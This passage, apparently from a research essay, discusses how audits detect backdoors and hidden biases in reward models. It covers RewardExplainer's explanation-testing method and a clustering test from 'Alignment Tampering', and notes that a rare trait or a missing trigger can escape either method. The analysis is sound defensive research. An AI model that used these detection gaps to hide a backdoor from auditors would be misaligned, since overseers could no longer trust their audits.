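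The audit also needs a trait to count and prompts on which it appears. A backdoored reward model would pass if none of the prompts contained its trigger. *RewardExplainer* (2026) suggests one way to find traits to test. It generates explanations of why a reward model preferred one answer to another, tests them on altered answers, and groups those that hold up. It found six possible biases from 50 pairs scored by one reward model. But a trait with a base rate of 0.1 percent has only about a 10 percent chance of appearing in at least one of the 100 answers in those pairs. Pairing winners with random candidates would improve the odds, because selection has already concentrated the trait among the winners.

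The test in *Alignment Tampering* looks for two clusters of answers and can be run without suspecting anything specific beforehand. It scored a prompt with the trigger higher than one without it 74 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. However, it depends on the sampler writing both kinds of answer often. A trait with a base rate of 1 percent would appear in about five of 512 answers, too few to form a visible cluster.
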